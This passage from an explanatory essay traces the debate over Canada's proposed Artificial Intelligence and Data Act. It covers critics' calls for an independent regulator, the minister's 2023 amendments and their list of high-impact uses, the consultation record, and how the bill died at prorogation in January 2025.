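Liauw and Krishnamurthy wanted to amend AIDA so that it covered federal institutions and had an independent regulator. They described this as following the European model, in which each country would name an authority to enforce the EU act, with a largely advisory board above those authorities. Canada's Privacy Commissioner was a closer match for the independence they had in mind. They cited the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, which recommended making the AI commissioner an independent agent of Parliament and having a separate tribunal impose penalties.

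Scassa would have relied more on existing regulators. She proposed giving more money and new powers to the commissioners responsible for competition, privacy and human rights, and more authority where needed to regulators in transportation, health and finance. For example, the Canadian Human Rights Commission could have taken a more proactive role against biased AI, since AIDA borrowed its grounds of discrimination from the law that the commission administers. She also wanted the federal and provincial governments to develop common standards, which could have reduced the gaps in Parliament's jurisdiction.

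This plan would have used regulators' existing expertise, but the government had pointed out that many sensitive uses of AI fell under no sectoral regulator. Scassa also suggested that the government consider an independent agency, or a larger role for an existing one, to oversee rules like AIDA's. Testifying after the bill died, she proposed a national coordinating body to make rules more consistent and hear people's concerns about AI in both sectors. A later minister, Evan Solomon, also endorsed an independent regulator, though for online safety and privacy, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026).

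Some industry-minded critics thought that AIDA already covered too much. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued this in March 2024, after the minister had proposed a list of high-impact uses. ITIF's *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* described a family-owned phone repair shop that uses AI to decide which customers to serve first, based on which parts are available. The amended bill would have put the shop in the same class as a company using AI to price life insurance. However, Rachel Curran of Meta, which owns Facebook, told the committee that the original AIDA was "a pretty good bill", according to openparliament.ca, though she had concerns about some of the amendments.

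The repair shop is a good reason to exempt harmless uses, as the EU did, and doing so would not have conflicted with stronger oversight of dangerous ones. ITIF went further and recommended starting over and strengthening existing laws, a position that partly overlaps with Scassa's. It argued that the government's examples did not justify a new act. One was a hiring tool that discriminated against women, which ITIF identified as an Amazon experiment. According to ITIF, Amazon found the bias itself, never used the tool to evaluate applicants and ended the project in 2017.

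Amazon did what AIDA would have required, without a law requiring it. But we can learn little from the case about companies that do not test their tools. Human rights law already prohibited them from discriminating, but applicants who never learned of the bias would have had no reason to complain.

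## Did the minister's amendments answer the criticism, and how did the bill end?

The amendments would have settled which AI systems AIDA covered and moved investigations from the minister to the commissioner. But the commissioner would have stayed inside ISED, and regulations would still have set most of the details of companies' duties. None of the amendments became law.

### Two months without a text

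When Champagne appeared before the industry committee on 26 September 2023, he described his proposed amendments but did not provide their text. According to openparliament.ca, he told members he would table it at clause-by-clause, the stage after the hearings when a committee votes on each part of a bill. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative member, called it "completely inconceivable" that the committee had to question witnesses without seeing amendments that would essentially define the bill (openparliament.ca).

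An outline of the amendments followed on 3 October. *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications…* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that the outline named health care, policing, justice and employment decisions, content moderation and search. The committee received the full wording for AIDA only on 28 November.

Geist, Scassa and Krishnamurthy all testified on 26 October, after the minister had outlined the amendments but before their text was available. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 092* (2023) records Geist's complaint that the minister's approach "broke the hearings", because witnesses were commenting on an old bill. Krishnamurthy, who had moved to the University of Colorado, repeated the complaint about the missing definition. He also wanted AIDA to ban some uses and to place at least some duties on every AI system, as he said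 the European law did.

Each witness had five minutes to cover both the privacy law and AIDA, and all three spent most of that time on privacy. Geist suggested shelving AIDA or studying it separately. Scassa called it "very seriously problematic" and offered to answer questions about it, but the members asked mainly about privacy. The hearing therefore added little to the detailed criticism of AIDA that Scassa and Krishnamurthy had already published.

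### The list of high-impact uses

Under the November text, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be concluded to fall within a list attached to the act. The list had seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal
2. decisions about whether to provide services to a person, which services, at what cost and in what order
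3. the use of biometric information to identify people without their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
4. the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms, including search engines and social media
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which another law already covered
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
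7. assistance to police and other peace officers in their law enforcement work

The cabinet could add, change or delete a class by regulation. Before doing so, it had to consider the effects on society and on individuals, including their health, safety and human rights; how severe and widespread those effects were; the circumstances of the people affected; and whether another law already dealt with the problem adequately. This is close to the EU arrangement that Sookman had found missing from AIDA. It answered most of the complaint about the missing definition, although a later cabinet could have removed hiring from the list without a vote in Parliament.

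The list raised new objections. Geist had told the committee in October that he found it "very puzzling" to treat search and social media algorithms like AI used by police or hospitals, and that he knew of no other country doing so. The government kept these algorithms on the list. In a guide to the amendments, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry argued that they shape what people read and how freely they can express themselves, even when they do no immediate harm to anyone's health or livelihood.

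The second class was so broad that it covered trivial decisions, such as those of the repair shop in ITIF's example. According to the guide, low-risk uses would require little effort, but companies would have had to wait for regulations to learn how much was required.

### The hiring tool after the amendments

Under the amendments, the company selling résumé-screening software would finally have known that AIDA covered its product and which duties were its own. They replaced the broad category of people "responsible" for a system with separate duties for whoever supplied the underlying machine learning model, whoever first put the finished system on the market, and whoever managed its operation, which in this example might be an employer. Adrian Schauer, who runs a home care software company, praised this division when he testified in December.

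Section 10 listed eight things the seller had to ensure before the tool first went on the market. Six requirements, including the assessment of adverse impacts, the measures against bias and the features that would allow human oversight, referred directly to regulations. The seventh concerned any machine learning model inside the tool and relied on another section that also depended on regulations. The eighth was to test whether the measures against bias worked, but regulations would have governed those measures too.

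So regulations would still have determined which tests the seller had to run and how large a gap between men and women was acceptable. If the tool was already on sale when the duties took effect, the company would have had until a date set by regulation to comply.

The amendments may have weakened the bill for job applicants on one point. They replaced the duty to notify the minister of "material harm" with a duty on the operator to respond to "serious harm" by stopping the system, fixing it and reporting to the commissioner. The motions defined neither term, but the guide gave death and bodily harm as examples of serious harm. Losing a job opportunity because of a biased tool might well not have counted as serious harm.

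### Chatbots and other general-purpose systems

The bill as tabled had no separate rules for systems such as ChatGPT, which people can use for many purposes. The amendments required whoever first released such a system to assess its foreseeable uses, reduce the risks and test whether the safeguards worked. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, they also had to make their best efforts to ensure that people could recognize the output as AI-generated, unaided or with free software. According to the guide, the technology for marking such output was still being developed.

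A qualified outside party would then have had to check the company's compliance before release. The amendments required no such check for high-impact systems, so a chatbot would have needed an independent assessment but a specialized hiring tool would not. A system could belong to both categories, so a vendor that built an employer's screening tool on a chatbot could have faced both sets of duties.

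One new rule applied to all AI systems. If a person might reasonably mistake a system for a human, whoever managed it had to make sure it promptly identified itself as AI. This answered a small part of the complaint that AIDA ignored systems below the high-impact threshold, but it did nothing about bias in those systems.

### A stronger commissioner in the same department

The guide acknowledged concerns that the minister had too much power and a conflict of interest. Under the amendments, the AI and Data Commissioner would have taken over investigations and published a report every year. During an audit, the commissioner could have entered business premises, copied data and tested AI systems. The minister could have asked for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, unless there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or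 was likely to.

That refusal power would have been a real safeguard against political pressure to pursue a company, but the amended bill offered less protection against pressure to leave one alone. The commissioner would still have been an ISED official, the amendments added no security of tenure, and only the minister could have ordered a company to fix or withdraw its system. If the post was vacant, the minister would also have exercised the commissioner's powers.

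Routine inspections would have improved somewhat. The commissioner could have demanded a company's "accountability framework" without suspecting any violation. This new document would have set out the company's staff roles, training and policies on risk and data, but it did not have to include test results. The commissioner would normally have needed grounds for an audit to see whether the hiring tool was biased, and the amendments gave rejected applicants no formal way to provide those grounds through a complaint.

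The main objections fared as follows.

| Objection | November 2023 text | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a high-impact system | Seven classes, which the cabinet could change | Mostly |
| Duties left to regulations | Clearer division of duties, with most details still to come | Partly |
| Administrative penalties left to regulations | No change | No |
| Harm to groups ignored | Definition of harm unchanged, but the cabinet had to weigh effects on society when changing the list | Partly |
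| Federal institutions excluded | No change for the institutions, but the list included tools that companies sell to police and courts | Partly |
| Defence and intelligence excluded | No change | No |
| Minister in charge of enforcement | Commissioner investigates, minister gives the orders | Partly |
| No complaints process or compensation | No change | No |

The amendments only partly answered the criticism about group harm. Effects on society could determine which systems went on the list of high-impact systems, but the maker of a listed system had to mitigate only biased output and "harm", which the bill still defined as harm to individuals.

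Scassa concluded that the government had left AIDA's "overall structure and approach" in place, while Fekete, Ip and Kardash, of the law firm Osler, called the same amendments a "wholesale change". The government had almost entirely rewritten the sections on companies' duties, which fits the lawyers' description. But a department that promoted AI would still have written and enforced much of the law, so Scassa's description fits the parts the Ottawa commentators had criticized most.

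### The witnesses who wanted the bill passed

Two other University of Ottawa professors, Céline Castets-Renard and Jennifer Quaid, testified on 5 December 2023, a week after the text of the amendments came out. Quaid, a specialist in corporate criminal liability and competition law, had not been prominent in the earlier debate. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 101* (2023), the two professors had also submitted a written brief, and Castets-Renard based both the brief and her testimony on the amendments. Généreux said at the same meeting that he had not yet had a chance to read the amendments.

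Castets-Renard praised the amendments, especially the separate treatment of general-purpose systems, and thought the approach was compatible with Europe's. She still wanted the act to deal with unacceptable uses, such as widespread facial recognition, and to account for collective risks. She also thought the act was too narrow and should cover the public sector, with cooperation from the provinces.

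Quaid's proposals were mostly about enforcement. She wanted companies to report at regular intervals, so that officials would learn how the industry worked before something went wrong. She suggested an agency like the Competition Bureau, with its own specialized staff, because a single commissioner could not do the job. She also raised the possibility of letting individuals sue. Much of this agreed with earlier work by Scassa and by Liauw and Krishnamurthy, but Quaid drew the opposite conclusion about the bill, telling members that "delay is just not an option".

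The disagreement was largely about whether Parliament would later improve a weak law. Quaid said no law is perfect but this one could be improved later. In October, Geist had urged the committee to put getting the law right ahead of passing it quickly, warning that the committee's choices might still be in force in 2035 or 2040. Canada's private-sector privacy law, on which he had first testified in 1999, required a review after five years, but he said that the government took years more to act on the first review and that there had been no effective review since.

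Canada's record with privacy law supports Geist, but his argument also depends on a better bill arriving reasonably soon. Champagne had warned that without AIDA, AI systems in many industries would go unregulated for years.

### Who was consulted, and when?

At the October hearing, Brenda McPhail said that AIDA had received "virtually no public consultation" before the government put it in Bill C-27. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, replied that AIDA "went through over 300 consultations", according to the record of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

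The committee then asked for details, and Champagne (2023) supplied a list of 314 meetings that his office and department had held. The first took place on 23 June 2022, a week after he tabled the bill, and the last on 25 September 2023, the day before he testified. The list covered all of Bill C-27 and related issues, so it included meetings about privacy. Six of the meetings were round tables on a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies.

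Turnbull's figure was therefore correct for meetings on the whole bill but wrong for meetings on AIDA alone. It also wasn't relevant to McPhail's point, which was about the period before the bill existed.

The list does show that the government heard from critics. Scassa appears seven times, and Martin-Bariteau, Lévesque and CIPPIC once each. Geist, Quaid and Castets-Renard do not appear by name. Businesses had access much more often. Microsoft had 15 entries of its own, and the Canadian Bankers Association and the Canadian Marketing Association had 12 each. The Privacy Commissioner's office had 15, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association had one.

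These counts don't measure how much influence anyone had, and a company affected by both halves of the bill had reason to ask for more meetings. But private meetings are a poor substitute for a public consultation, where anyone can respond and everyone can read the government's questions. Erica Ifill told the committee in December that Black and Indigenous people, disabled people and other groups likely to suffer from biased AI had not been meaningfully consulted.

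The amendments did not end the dispute. In BCCLA's *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (2023), a letter dated 14 December, civil society organizations and individuals asked the committee to recommend starting again. They did not want ISED to lead the new consultation alone, because they thought it had favoured industry the first time.

### How the bill died

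The committee had still not finished with the bill when the session ended on 6 January 2025. That day, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. Some accounts wrongly give the date as 5 January.

Prorogation legally ended the bill; AIDA was never defeated in a vote. The House can revive a bill in a later session of the same Parliament, but an election was called in March before another session began.

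The bill was still vulnerable to this after two and a half years because it had moved slowly. Ten months passed between its tabling and the vote that sent it to committee, and five more passed before the hearings began. The government didn't produce the text of its amendments until 17 months after tabling. AIDA was also in the same bill as two privacy statutes, so trouble with any of the three could delay the others. That was one reason Geist had wanted to separate them.

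Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber of McGill University argued in 2025 that the government's missed opportunities had delayed the act until it died. They criticized the weak public consultation and ISED's attempt to regulate AI while promoting it. Their account of the opposition to AIDA is persuasive, but it is less convincing on why the bill died when it did. A bill with the same faults could have passed if the government had made it a priority early on, and prorogation could still have ended a better one.

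### After AIDA

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology began a new study of AI on 9 March 2026 (*Evidence Number 027*, 2026). Fourteen months after AIDA died, members were again hearing witnesses on what Canada should do. This partly supports Quaid's warning about delay, but it does not prove that the amended bill would have worked.

Testifying at that first meeting, Scassa proposed a role for a national coordinating body. The amended AIDA would have given part of that role to its commissioner, who could have shared information with the regulators of privacy, competition, human rights, health, transport and finance.

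The government has turned to narrower bills. Bill C-34 deals with chatbots and Bill C-36 with privacy, so Parliament can consider the two subjects separately, as Geist had recommended. The independent regulator that Evan Solomon has endorsed is closer to what the Ottawa commentators wanted than an official inside ISED would be.

Critics could still raise the objection to deferred rules again. The news outlet Unpublished reported that the new privacy provisions would go to a digital regulator that did not yet exist. Parliament can reasonably leave technical details to such a body, particularly an independent one. But if the bills also let the regulator decide whom they cover or what companies must do, members will have reason to ask, as Elizabeth May did in 2023, when they will know what a bill means.
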